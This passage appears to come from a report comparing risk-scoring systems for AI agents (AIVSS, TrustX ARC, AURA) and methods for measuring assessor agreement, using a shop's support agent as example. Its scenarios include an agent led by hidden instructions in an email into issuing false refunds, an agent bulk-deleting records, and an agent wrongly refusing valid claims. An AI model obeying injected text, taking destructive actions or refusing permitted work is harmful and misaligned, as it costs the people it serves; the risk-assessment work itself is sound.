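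Software could catch some of these slips. *ARCvisor* (2025), a paper on a tool for applying such frameworks, describes compliance by spreadsheet and manual audit as error-prone and inconsistent. But software cannot determine whether a failure deserves a 2 or a 4 unless someone has defined the levels. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has not yet been evaluated empirically.

The two minimums also exclude risks that are severe but rare. If the shop used its own levels with Researcher's minimums, none of its four scenarios would count as relevant. Lowering the minimum for likelihood to 3, as in the web-app example, would make only B relevant. C would still be excluded because its likelihood level is 1, even though it has the highest possible impact level and the largest expected loss. The shop would therefore not have to adopt the safeguards that the framework recommends for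 deletions, such as human approval for destructive changes and a way to recover deleted files.

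## Scoring systems built for AI agents

A likelihood-impact grid uses only two ratings per risk, and neither directly measures what distinguishes an agent from other software. Several newer systems rate many properties, such as how freely the agent acts and how long it remembers, and combine the ratings into a composite score, which is a single number or tier. These systems define their levels in more detail than many grids do, so assessors rely less on their own judgment. But the rule for combining the ratings can affect the score more than the ratings themselves do, and none of the three main systems comes with evidence that higher scores correspond to greater harm.

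### How AIVSS scores a flaw

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) comes from OWASP, the organisation behind the top-ten list of agent risks. Version 0.8, which appears to be the latest, was released on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

AIVSS starts from a flaw's score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. AIVSS requires CVSS version 4.0, which bases the score on how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how badly an attack would affect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the flawed system and of others connected to it.

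OWASP argues that the same flaw does more damage in an agent. If a passive reporting tool has a flaw that exposes its database, that is already dangerous. An agent with the same flaw could read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor. AIVSS therefore adds an uplift to the CVSS score:

**AIVSS score = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × factor sum ÷ 10 × threat multiplier) × mitigation factor**

- The **factor sum** is the total of ten ratings of the agent's properties. Each rating is 0 if the property is absent, 0.5 if it is limited and 1 if it is fully present.
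- The **threat multiplier** is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.50 if no exploit is known. The default is 0.97.
- The **mitigation factor** is 1.00 for absent or weak safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The default is 1.00.

The uplift fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so the total cannot exceed 10. Assessors round the total to one decimal place and assign a severity band: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0.

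### Scoring a flaw in the support agent

In Scenario C, the shop's agent deletes records in bulk. This could result from a flaw in the agent's database tool, which accepts a request to delete any number of records. In this example, the flaw has a CVSS score of 6.9, a researcher has shown how to exploit it, and the shop has no safeguard against it. Two assessors then rate the ten factors.

| Factor | What earns a 1 | Assessor 1 | Assessor 2 |
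|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without a person's approval | 1 | 1 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 0.5 | 1 |
| Language | Turns plain-language instructions directly into actions | 1 | 1 |
| Context | Bases its decisions on broad signals from its surroundings | 0.5 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Behaves very differently from run to run, with weak guardrails | 0.5 | 1 |
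| Opacity | Leaves no way to trace why it acted | 0.5 | 1 |
| Persistence | Keeps memory across sessions | 1 | 1 |
| Identity | Takes on other roles or permissions while running | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works in a complex network of agents | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0 | 0 |
| **Factor sum** | | **5** | **7** |

For Assessor 1, the gap is 10 − 6.9 = 3.1 and the uplift is 3.1 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.5, so the flaw scores 8.4 (High). Assessor 2 rates four factors half a point higher, which raises the uplift to 2.1 and the score to 9.0 (Critical).

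Neither assessor has made an obvious mistake. The agent has a short list of permitted tools, which suggests 0.5, but OWASP gives SQL, a database query language, as an example of a tool that scores 1. The agent's logs record what it did but not why. The rubric lists "black box" reasoning under 0.5 and an inability to trace why an action happened under 1, so the same logs fit both levels. The context rating depends on whether one customer's emails and orders count as narrow or broad signals, and the non-determinism rating depends on whether the shop's refund policy counts as a strict guardrail.

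The threat multiplier makes less difference here. With Assessor 1's ratings, the score would be 7.7 if no exploit were known and 8.5 if attackers were already using one, and both are High. OWASP sets the values for a demonstrated exploit and a real attack close together because attacks on agents often need only ordinary language and other AI systems can quickly turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. The multiplier doesn't account for how often an incident is expected, so the score would be the same whether the shop expected a bulk deletion every month or every hundred months.

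Assessors can account for a safeguard in two places in the formula. If the shop requires an employee to approve every bulk deletion, one assessor could lower the autonomy rating from 1 to 0, which gives 8.1. Another could keep the autonomy rating at 1 and rate the approval as a strong mitigation, which gives 5.6. A third could do both and get 5.4. The formula doesn't prevent this double counting, so assessors would have to agree in advance on where to count an approval step.

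Good records would at least show where the assessors disagreed. OWASP's machine-readable report template requires the CVSS details and all ten ratings, but the main text treats the factor sum and the other intermediate values as optional supporting evidence. The shop should use the template, because anyone who sees only the scores 8.4 and 9.0 cannot tell whether the assessors disagreed about the flaw or about the agent.

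### Where the scores bunch together

A factor sum of 9 is realistic for a powerful agent, since OWASP assigns that sum to an agent that attackers trick into misusing its tools. The table applies it, with a threat multiplier of 0.97, to a moderate flaw and a severe one. The last row shows the highest score any flaw could reach.

| Flaw | Weak or no mitigation | Partial mitigation | Strong mitigation |
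|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | 9.2 (Critical) | 7.7 (High) | 6.2 (Medium) |
| CVSS 9.0 | 9.9 (Critical) | 8.2 (High) | 6.6 (Medium) |
| Highest possible score | 10.0 (Critical) | 8.3 (High) | 6.7 (Medium) |

The two flaws are five points apart in CVSS but less than one point apart in AIVSS. Without mitigation, every flaw in this agent with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more is Critical. The severity band therefore depends almost entirely on the mitigation rating, a single choice among three levels.

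A strong mitigation rating caps every score at 6.7, so even the worst possible flaw rates no higher than Medium. If the shop worked only on High and Critical flaws, it would skip every flaw that an assessor had marked as strongly mitigated. OWASP reserves this rating for safeguards that are effective, tested and consistently enforceable in real use. An assessor who applies that standard will rarely give the rating, but one who accepts a provider's claim without checking it could hide a serious flaw. The cap also conflicts with the description of CVSS as the "baseline risk floor", because a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 and a factor sum of 9 would fall to 6.6.

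AIVSS separates flaws better in a less powerful agent. With Assessor 1's factor sum of 5 and no mitigation, a flaw in the support agent is rated High if its CVSS score is at least 4.1 and Critical if it is at least 8.0. But no flaw in this agent can be rated Low, because even a nearly harmless one, with a CVSS score of 0.1, would get an AIVSS score of 4.9.

If most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP reasonably advises constraining the agent, for instance by restricting its tools or shortening its memory, because the agent's powers are then the main source of risk. The shop would remove the agent's permission to delete in bulk before fixing each flaw that could trigger a deletion. This advice helps the shop choose a treatment, but it doesn't help a team choose which flaws to fix first when it has twenty Critical ones and time to fix three.

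### The document's cautions about its own numbers

OWASP warns that the scores are only ordinal, so assessors should not average them across flaws and should treat scores in the same band as equivalent. Scores of 9.4 and 9.7 should therefore have the same priority, while 6.8 and 7.2 should not, because they fall in different bands. The shop's two assessors would disagree about priority for the same reason, since their scores were 8.4 and 9.0.

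The formula's ratings are ordinal too. Adding them assumes that the step from no memory to memory within a session matters as much as the step from a fixed identity to a few controlled changes of role. The risk priority number is hard to interpret for the same reason. OWASP lists the factors that matter most for each type of risk, such as autonomy, tools and language for tool misuse, but the formula weights all ten factors equally.

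Some of the constants are provisional, including the lowest mitigation factor, 0.67. It reflects a judgement that no safeguard can remove all of an agent's risk. OWASP calls the value a "provisional anchor" that the designers set by consensus, and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their safeguards work.

OWASP's formula changed substantially between versions 0.5 and 0.8. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) used version 0.5 to score a supply-chain flaw, one that reaches the agent through outside software. The flaw had a CVSS score of 9.3 and an agent score of 1.0, and the result was 5.0, which is what averaging the two and multiplying by 0.97 would give. A supply-chain example in version 0.8 has the same CVSS score but a result of 9.7. The two examples may describe different flaws, but under the new formula a flaw with that CVSS score cannot score below 6.2,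 whatever its other ratings. An organization that rescored its flaws with version 0.8 could therefore see them move from Medium to Critical without any change in the agent.

### Does AIVSS change the order of the risks?

The uplift was meant to change the ranking of flaws as well as their scores. OWASP says that amplification "can significantly reshuffle the rank order" compared with CVSS, and that assessors should set priorities by the new order.

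Whether one agent's flaws are ranked differently from their CVSS order depends on how the assessor reads the rubric. Most of the factors sound like fixed properties of the agent, such as whether it keeps memory across sessions. If the shop rates its agent once and applies the same factor sum to every flaw, the flaws will stay in CVSS order unless their threat multipliers or mitigations differ. The order can change more freely if the assessor rates only the properties that matter for each flaw. OWASP does this in its examples, giving an assistant a 0 for tools because the attack doesn't involve them. A team that missed this convention could follow the rubric carefully and still produce a different ranking.

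Even with separate ratings for each flaw, AIVSS hardly changes the CVSS order of the document's ten worked examples. It reverses only one of their 45 pairs, in which cascading failures rise from 7.1 to 9.4 and identity impersonation from 7.4 to 9.3. The severity bands change much more. CVSS rates three of the examples Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low, whereas AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. An assessor who ranks by band alone would therefore have seven examples tied for first.

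At least one of the examples could also be scored differently. An attacker gradually changes an assistant's goals over a long conversation, and OWASP rates self-modification as 1 because the assistant updates its own goals. But under the rubric, a 1 is only for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or that write and run code, and an agent that can change only its own prompts or settings gets 0.5. A rating of 0.5 would lower the score from 7.1 to 6.7 and move the flaw from High to Medium.

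OWASP also surveyed its contributors in December 2025 about the relative severity of the ten risks, and calls the results an "external validation signal". The contributors ranked access control violations highest, followed closely by attacks on critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. But goal manipulation has the lowest score of the ten worked examples and comes last in the document's main list, which supposedly runs from most to least severe. The contributors ranked cascading failures near the bottom, but these are third in that list and have the fifth-highest score.

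The survey doesn't prove the scores wrong, because a worked example may not represent its whole category. It does little to support them either, since people who helped to build the system are not outside judges. The average rankings of the ten risks covered only 31% of the possible range, which OWASP takes as a sign that the risks are closely connected. Disagreement among the people surveyed could also explain the narrow range, because high and low rankings cancel out in an average.

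### TrustX ARC: the highest rating wins

Liu and colleagues at the Responsible AI Institute published the TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC) in July 2026. The framework puts a whole agent into one of three tiers. It is unrelated to GovTech Singapore's framework, which is also abbreviated ARC.

An assessor rates twelve dimensions from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Four concern how the agent works: its autonomy, the scope of its decisions, how far its steps build on one another, and its control over other agents. Another four concern its actions: what it may do, how many systems it reaches, how many people it could harm, and whether anyone can undo the damage. The last four concern data: how long the agent remembers, how sensitive its data is, what it could reveal by combining data, and how data could leave the system.

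The assessor also chooses an autonomy level, from L1 (the user directs every action) to L5 (the user can only watch). The published rule then sets the tier.

| Tier | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1, Low | Every rating is 1 and the average is below 1.5 |
| 2, Medium | The highest rating is 2, or the average is at least 1.5 |
| 3, High | Any rating is 3, or the autonomy level is L5 |

The average never helps to separate Low from Medium, although Liu and colleagues write that it does. Any rating of 2 or 3 already rules out the Low tier, and if every rating is 1, the average is 1, which is below the 1.5 cutoff. The tier is therefore the highest single rating, unless the autonomy level raises it. L5 always puts the agent in the High tier, while L3 and L4 can lift a borderline agent from Low to Medium.

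Twelve dimensions with three levels each allow 531,441 combinations of ratings. If the autonomy level is left aside, this rule rates one combination Low, 4,095 Medium and the other 99% High. Real agents are not spread evenly over the combinations, but the ratings of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues profile also skew high, with four High, three Medium and none Low.

The support agent's memory is enough to put it in the High tier, because memory that lasts across sessions is rated 3. If the shop removed the agent's access to email, refunds and customer records, it would be just a help page that remembers each visitor's preferred language. Even if its other eleven ratings were all 1, for an average of 1.17, it would stay in the same tier as an agent that could delete the customer database.

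Liu and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, because an average could hide the danger that matters most. For example, a system that helps people make decisions averages only 1.42, but it rates High solely because it may handle regulated medical or financial data. They expect early warnings to encourage developers to build safeguards while a product is still new. They also consider the objection that the rule could discourage useful products, such as the voice software that Britain's National Health Service adopted despite its high-risk features, but argue that stricter governance will help innovation in the long run.

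That defence works best if the tier determines how closely to examine an agent before launch. High-tier agents face outside validation, continuous monitoring and reporting to regulators, and missing a dangerous agent may be worse than reviewing a harmless one. The tier is less useful for tracking improvement. The support agent would also score a 3 for its power to issue payments, and probably another 3 for handling legally protected personal data. Even if the shop shortened the agent's memory and required approval for payments, the agent would still be High because of the data.

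The rule is also sensitive to small disagreements. Two assessors could agree on eleven dimensions, differ between 2 and 3 on the twelfth, and place the same agent in different tiers. The profile for agents that handle transactions shows how easily this could happen. Liu and colleagues describe these agents as able to execute payments, but give them a 1 for what they may do, the rating for agents that only read or advise. The profile also mentions account history kept across sessions, but gives memory a 2, the rating for memory within a session. An assessor who followed the rubric would give a 3 for both and move the agent from Medium to High. Liu and colleagues list subjective scoring as one of the framework's main limitations.

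### AURA: an average for each action

*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) scores individual actions, such as submitting a form. A team can use the framework before launch, or build it into the agent so that the agent checks each action before carrying it out. A language model scores the action's risk from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as privacy and reversibility, in each context that applies. People can review the scores, and the software stores them for use with similar actions later.

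The paper calls the total a gamma score, but gamma is only a label. The calculation is a weighted average:

**Gamma = the sum, over all dimensions, of dimension weight × (the sum, over its contexts, of context weight × risk score)**

**Normalised gamma = 100 × gamma ÷ the sum of the dimension weights**

The context weights within each dimension add up to 1, so the normalised score always falls between 0 and 100. In a sample set of thresholds, the agent may go ahead if the score is below 30, needs safeguards if it is between 30 and 60, and must refer the action to a person if it is above 60.

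Satta Chiris and Mishra illustrate this with an agent that wants to create an account on an untrusted website, using a person's contact details. The action scores 0.80 for consent, 0.72 for autonomy and 0.55 for reversibility, and its overall score is 0.58. The agent therefore pauses, asks the user to confirm the email address and verifies the user's identity. The example also uses cascading impact and privacy, but the paper does not give their scores or any of the weights, so readers cannot check the overall score. If the weights were equal, the two missing scores would have to add up to 0.83.

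Averaging can hide one severe risk among several small ones. Suppose the shop's agent is about to delete records in bulk. The action scores 0.1 each for consent, autonomy, cascading impact and privacy, but 1.0 for reversibility because there is no backup. With equal weights, the total is 28, which is low enough under the sample thresholds for the agent to go ahead.

AURA partly remedies this by also measuring how unevenly the risk is spread, on a scale from 0 to 100. The deletion would score 72. Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend reviewing the outliers when the average is low but the spread is high. But the sample thresholds use only the average, so the shop would have to add a rule about the spread.

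*AgentAudit* (2026) scores an agent from 0 to 100 on ten components, with higher scores for more trustworthy agents, and takes a weighted average. If the score for security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity is 29.9 or lower, the total is capped at 30. For example, if security counted for a tenth of the total, an agent that scored 20 for security and 95 for everything else would average 87.5, but the cap would reduce its total to 30. Unlike TrustX ARC, *AgentAudit* uses the average to distinguish between agents that have no critical failure. But an agent can still get a high average despite a severe failure in one of the other seven components, and a security score of 30.0 doesn't trigger the cap, while 29.9 does.

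AURA's use of a language model adds another source of variation. The model can propose new dimensions for each action as well as score them, so two teams might rate different properties. Satta Chiris and Mishra acknowledge that such models can respond differently to statements that mean the same thing, and they bring in human reviewers when the framework detects uncertainty. Storing past scores makes the results more consistent because an identical action gets its earlier score again, but if that score was wrong, the agent will repeat the mistake.

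### What each system ranks, and the evidence behind it

The three main systems score different things, so their results are not interchangeable.

| System | What gets the score | Published support for the scores |
|---|---|---|
| AIVSS | A flaw in an agent | Ten worked examples and a survey of contributors |
| TrustX ARC | A whole agent | Seven illustrative profiles |
| AURA | An action in its context | One worked example |

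The shop wants to rank risk scenarios, but none of these units is a risk scenario. TrustX ARC gives the support agent a single tier, so scenarios A, B, C and D all tie. They would also tie under MSD's levels of agency.

AIVSS comes closer, since the shop could score the flaws behind the false refunds in A, the disclosures in B and the deletions in C. Scenario D is harder to score, because an agent that misreads the refund policy and refuses a valid claim may have no security flaw for CVSS to rate. Yet D costs the shop more each month than A.

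AURA can score a refusal as an action. But it scores each action separately, while much of the harm from D comes from repetition. A 40-euro refusal would probably be scored as minor each time, even if the agent made 50 a month. AURA may also score A inaccurately, because a false refund and a genuine one are the same action. The scores would differ only if the software detected the hidden instructions in the email, and if it could do that reliably, the agent could simply refuse to follow them.

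The published material shows how to use each system, but not whether its scores correspond to actual harm. Liu and colleagues describe their profiles as illustrations of typical agents, not assessments of real ones. Satta Chiris and Mishra say the "observed" benefits of their example include fewer unintended registrations and data leaks, but they report no measurements. OWASP expects to learn from organisations that use AIVSS, and is developing a companion method based on decision trees.

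*Beyond the Mandate* offers some practical evidence for AIVSS. The paper scores 48 threats to a protocol for payments by AI agents, separately for each type of deployment, and rates eight of them High in at least one. The researchers then built a test system and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight, which shows that the high-scoring threats were real. But to test whether the scores rank threats correctly, they would also have had to attack a sample of the lower-scoring ones and compare the damage.

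## Testing whether different assessors reach the same ranking

Testing whether two assessors apply the same written rules in the same way requires giving them the same cases separately and comparing their answers. The shop's four scenarios are too few for this test, so suppose its team writes 20 for the support agent.

### Setting up the test

Every assessor gets the same case file, which stays unchanged during the test. The shop's file would contain the model version, the agent's tools and permissions, its safeguards, a month of logs, the backup arrangements and the written scenarios. It would also name the scoring method, because *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* compared CVSS with other scoring systems and found that they agreed only about as often as expected by chance.

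Assessors fill gaps in the file with their own assumptions. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) examines how language models score reports of software flaws. One report didn't say who calls the vulnerable function, and some of the models' labels for how an attacker would reach it were the opposite of the official one. The two assessors in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* differed mainly where documents described a security practice but no file showed that anyone enforced it. They settled these cases by giving the lower score. The shop needs a similar rule for missing facts, such as "if nobody has tested the backups, assume the records are lost".

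The assessors then work separately, because scores from people who can see each other's work are weak evidence of agreement. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared CVSS scores from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) with those from other authorised bodies, such as software vendors. The odds of a disagreement were about eight times higher when the other body published first than when the NVD did. One possible reason is that some bodies follow a score the NVD has already published.

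Hiding the total score from assessors also helps. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people who use CVSS at work, and one participant described choosing an attack route arbitrarily to force a Low score. The trial in *Beyond the Mandate* avoided this problem because its raters never chose an overall severity. Half the raters came from universities and half from industry, and all first practised on two examples that did not count.

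### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases to which both assessors gave the same rating. It is easy to understand but doesn't account for agreement by chance. Two assessors who rate nearly every case High will often agree, even without reading the case files.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two assessors classify the shop's 20 scenarios as follows.

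| | Assessor 2: High | Assessor 2: Medium | Assessor 2: Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessor 1: High** | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| **Assessor 1: Medium** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| **Assessor 1: Low** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 |

The two assessors agreed on 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 of the 20 scenarios, or 70%. Each rated 60% of the scenarios High, 30% Medium and 10% Low. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on average on 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, or 46%, of the scenarios. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.46) ÷ (1 − 0.46) = 0.44, which means the assessors achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

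Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally, although High against Low is a worse disagreement than High against Medium. Weighted kappa penalizes smaller disagreements less. For the table, it is 0.55 with linear weights, where the penalty is proportional to the distance between the two ratings, and 0.67 with quadratic weights, where the penalty is proportional to the square of that distance. If two of the six disagreements had been between High and Low and the other four between High and Medium, plain kappa would still be 0.44, but quadratic-weighted kappa would fall to 0.33.

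The 30 ratings in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* produced an unweighted kappa of 0.41, a linearly weighted kappa of 0.58 and a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.73. Anyone reporting a kappa should therefore name the version and choose it before seeing the results.

Rank correlation measures how closely assessors' final rankings agree. One version, Kendall's tau, is the number of scenario pairs that two assessors put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. If one assessor ranks the shop's original scenarios C, B, D, A and another ranks them C, B, A, D, they agree on the order of five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67.

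Tau would also be 0.67 if the two assessors had disagreed on the order of C and B instead, but they would then start work on different risks. So the shop should also check how many scenarios appear in both assessors' top three or five.

Two assessors can rank risks in the same order without agreeing on a single rating. This happens when one scores every scenario exactly one level higher than the other. The difference doesn't affect which risks to fix first, but it can change which risks exceed a limit.

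### What a kappa of 0.44 means for a regulator

Suppose two firms run the same agent, face the same 20 scenarios and each employ one of these assessors. Both firms report 12 High risks, 6 Medium and 2 Low, but they rate six of the scenarios differently. A regulator who compares only the totals will miss these differences, and one who compares each scenario may conclude that the firms have different safeguards, when only the assessors differ.

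High ratings are more dependable than Medium ratings. Assessor 2 chose High in 10 of the 12 cases where Assessor 1 did, but chose Medium in only 3 of the 6 cases where Assessor 1 did. The regulator could therefore put some trust in a High rating, but should give little weight to a difference between one firm's Medium and another's High or Low.

Twenty scenarios also give only a rough estimate of kappa. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.82, so true agreement could be anywhere from close to chance to very good. A kappa of 0.44 counts as "moderate" under a common convention, but a regulator can't judge from that label whether the ratings are good enough to justify a fine.

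A regulator comparing two firms could ask each firm's assessor to rate the same set of invented cases. If their ratings differ, some of the difference between the firms' reports probably comes from the assessors. Alternatively, one assessor could rate both firms, which removes differences between assessors but leaves that assessor's own mistakes.

### Discussing the differences and testing again

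The shop should keep the first scores unchanged and then ask the assessors to explain each difference. If they relied on different facts, the shop should add a line to the case file that states the relevant facts. If they read "bulk deletion" differently, the definition should say how many records count as bulk. If they disagree about how much an unfair refusal matters, someone with the authority to make that value judgement has to decide.

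Some differences between assessors' scores should remain. Zhang and colleagues discussed conflicting scores with the NVD, six other scoring bodies and seven further experts. One explanation was that a company may distribute software with an extra protection switched on by default, which makes a flaw less severe in its version than in the original. Similarly, the agent's provider and the shop could both be right about scenario C if only the shop has backups. They should then record two versions of the scenario instead of agreeing on a single score.

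Discussion can raise agreement between assessors. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), experts scored material about web attacks. Weighted kappa between pairs of experts was 0.22 to 0.41 before they calibrated their scoring and 0.93 to 0.97 afterwards.

Some of that gain may come from assessors remembering the agreed answers. A fourth expert who rechecked the scores had an agreement of 0.85 on the main set but only 0.59 on a separate validation set, where 1 is perfect agreement. The shop should therefore write 20 new scenarios for its second round and add an assessor who missed the discussion. If only the original pair agree, they share an understanding that the written definitions do not convey.

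### How consistently professionals score software flaws

CVSS has far more users than any scoring system for agents, so researchers could test it on a larger scale. Wunder and colleagues recruited 196 CVSS users with an average of 6.5 years' experience using it. Each scored four flaws from written descriptions. The researchers focused on three ratings that depend relatively little on where the software runs.

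- **Scope** records whether a flaw affects anything beyond the vulnerable component. For each of the five flaws examined, about 60% of participants chose one answer and 40% the other.
- **User interaction** records whether a victim has to do something for the attack to work. If an attacker has planted malicious code on a web page, the victim still has to visit the page. The official examples count this as interaction, but only 58% of participants did.
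- **Attack vector** records how an attacker reaches the flaw. For a flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70% chose "network" and 30% chose "local".

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had originally scored. Of these participants, 68% changed the severity level of at least one flaw, and 51 of the 118 repeated ratings were at a different level. Two assessors are unlikely to agree more often than one assessor agrees with herself, so the shop should also have the same person repeat a few cases.

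More experienced participants were not more accurate. Those who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. The participants were volunteers and saw only short descriptions, so their results may differ from those of a team that can inspect the software. But they reported spending a median of five minutes on each assessment at work, which leaves little time for inspection.

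Zhang and colleagues used published scores instead of a survey. Of the 43,997 flaws that both the NVD and another body had scored, 26,931 (61%) had conflicting scores. When they disagreed with the NVD, software vendors tended to score flaws about 1.2 points higher on the ten-point scale, while security researchers scored them about 1.1 points lower. An assessor's role may therefore affect scores in a predictable direction, which is a reason to include both the provider's staff and the shop's in a test.

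Individual organisations also rated similar flaws differently. Zhang and colleagues grouped flaws from the same source that had the same description, type of weakness and product. Microsoft's ratings differed within 75 of 159 such groups, and Cisco's within 4 of 41. Some of these differences may be justified, because organisations reuse template descriptions for flaws that are not identical. Still, the contrast between the two companies suggests that consistency depends on both CVSS and how an organisation applies it. Agreement has improved since 2025.

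### Classifying AI systems and agents

Research on AI classification has often tested whether the categories fit rather than whether assessors agree. In 2023, while the EU AI Act was still a draft, the German initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies. It put 18% in the high-risk class and 42% in a lower one, but could not classify the other 40%. These figures measure how often the draft left the class unclear, but not how often two assessors would have chosen different classes. They are also out of date, since the final Act added exemptions and the European Commission has drafted guidelines with worked examples. Those guidelines would be a good subject for a test with separate assessors.

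Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, classify agent platforms on six axes: architecture, security, tools, execution, level of autonomy and place of deployment. They call this method reproducible. To evaluate it, they classify eight platforms and find that each has a different profile. This is a weak test because the axes allow 6,400 combinations, so eight profiles chosen at random would all differ more than 99% of the time.

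Li and colleagues also classified over 50 projects derived from one platform, OpenClaw, and concluded that most changes concerned security, execution and deployment. But their table of 11 such projects lists three that changed architecture, three that changed security, two that changed execution and one that changed deployment.

Neither evaluation measures whether separate coders would assign the same categories. They might disagree about OpenClaw, for example. Its designers expected users to approve each action, which is level 2 on the autonomy axis, but many users choose "allow always", which amounts to level 4. Li and colleagues record both levels. A coder who had to choose one could defend either, depending on whether the instructions referred to the design or to actual use.

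### What moves a risk up or down in practice

Assessors can also disagree because they are answering different questions. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents. Each developer ranked five risks, drawn at random from those they considered relevant to their product, and explained the order. The table shows how many developers raised each consideration.

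| Consideration | Developers | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the agent's work | 14 | Up if the risk could make it inaccurate, inconsistent or slow |
| Confidence in the model, tools and design | 14 | Down if the developer trusted them |
| Adoption by users | 13 | Up if the risk could cost users' trust or frustrate them |
| Failures after launch | 12 | Up if they would be severe |
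| Legal compliance | 11 | Up if a breach could bring penalties |
| Business objectives | 9 | Up if clients were worried, down if the issue lay outside current plans |
| Difficulty of mitigation | 9 | Up if nobody fully understood the remedy, down if it looked easy |

Only some of these considerations concern the size of the risk. One developer ranked leaks of proprietary data high partly because how to prevent them was "not fully understood yet". Another put off the risk of exploiting users' trust because it came later on the product's road map. Developers paid less attention to wider harms, such as the loss of jobs and of users' privacy.

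A developer with these habits might rank C last because the shop can easily remove the permission to delete records in bulk. Another might rank it first because it would be the worst failure after launch. Neither has misread the evidence. The easy fix is a good reason to act on C quickly, but it doesn't make the risk small while the agent still has the permission.

The shop could separate these questions by asking assessors to rate likelihood and impact before they record the cost of a remedy, client concerns or deadlines. Those factors can still affect which risks it addresses first, but they should have their own column. In the wider interviews, 22 of the 35 developers said that safeguards added engineering costs, and 15 described limited responsibility for risks in other teams' components. If such concerns affect the impact score without anyone noticing, a later assessor cannot tell whether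 a risk was rated low because it was small or because addressing it was inconvenient.

Lee and colleagues studied one company and chose developers who had already worked on agent risks. The developers also ranked different risks in different products, so the study shows how rankings can diverge but not how often they do.

### Language models as assessors

A language model can rate hundreds of scenarios quickly, so an organisation may want to use one as its second assessor. But two models are a poor substitute for two people because they can make the same mistakes. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models on more than 31,000 software flaws. The models tended to misclassify many of the same flaws, and combining their answers improved the results only marginally.

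Models can also rate risks consistently higher or lower than people do. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models rated cybersecurity risks 1.66 points lower on average than human experts did. If the gap were the same for every risk, the ranking would not change, but a risk just above the threshold for treatment could drop below it.

A model's final score may not follow from its own ratings. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's written CVSS score matched its written ratings in only 3.4% of cases. Calculating the severity level from the ratings raised accuracy from 20.8% to 43.5%, but the average error in the numerical score grew from 1.58 to 2.08. The shop should therefore ask a model only for the individual ratings and calculate the score separately,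 as it would with human assessors. The score can then be traced to the ratings, though it won't necessarily be more accurate.

Training a model on past scores does not solve the problem if those scores reflect one organisation's habits. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on one source's CVSS ratings could lose as much as 40% of their accuracy on another's. A model trained on the provider's old assessments might closely reproduce the provider's scores but be of little use for assessing the shop's own risks.

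### Agreement that comes from crude or vague categories

The easiest way to raise agreement is to use fewer categories. The table reuses the earlier 20 pairs of ratings but merges some of the classes. The last column shows how many of the 190 pairs of scenarios an assessor orders by putting the two scenarios in different classes.

| Classes | Agreement | Kappa | Pairs put in order |
|---|---|---|---|
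| High, Medium, Low | 70% | 0.44 | 108 |
| High, not High | 80% | 0.58 | 96 |
| High or Medium, Low | 90% | 0.44 | 36 |
| One class for everything | 100% | Undefined | 0 |

Merging the classes raised agreement from 70% to 100%, even though no assessor changed their mind about any scenario, and it left the classes useless for ranking. Kappa only partly guards against this, because it also rises when Medium and Low merge. The number of scenario pairs that the classes put in order falls as classes merge, so test results should include it beside the agreement figures.

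Kappa can also be misleadingly low. If two assessors each rate 19 of 20 scenarios High and a different one Low, they agree on 90% of the scenarios, but their kappa is about −0.05. A table of how often each assessor used each class makes both problems visible.

*Beyond the Mandate* shows how far measures of agreement can diverge. Pairs of raters gave the same severity band 92.3% of the time. Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance and is less sensitive than kappa to lopsided categories, was 0.98. Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.98. The bands were wide, and few of the threats in the full catalogue reached High. The trial measured agreement only on the bands, so the raters may have ordered the threats within a band quite differently.

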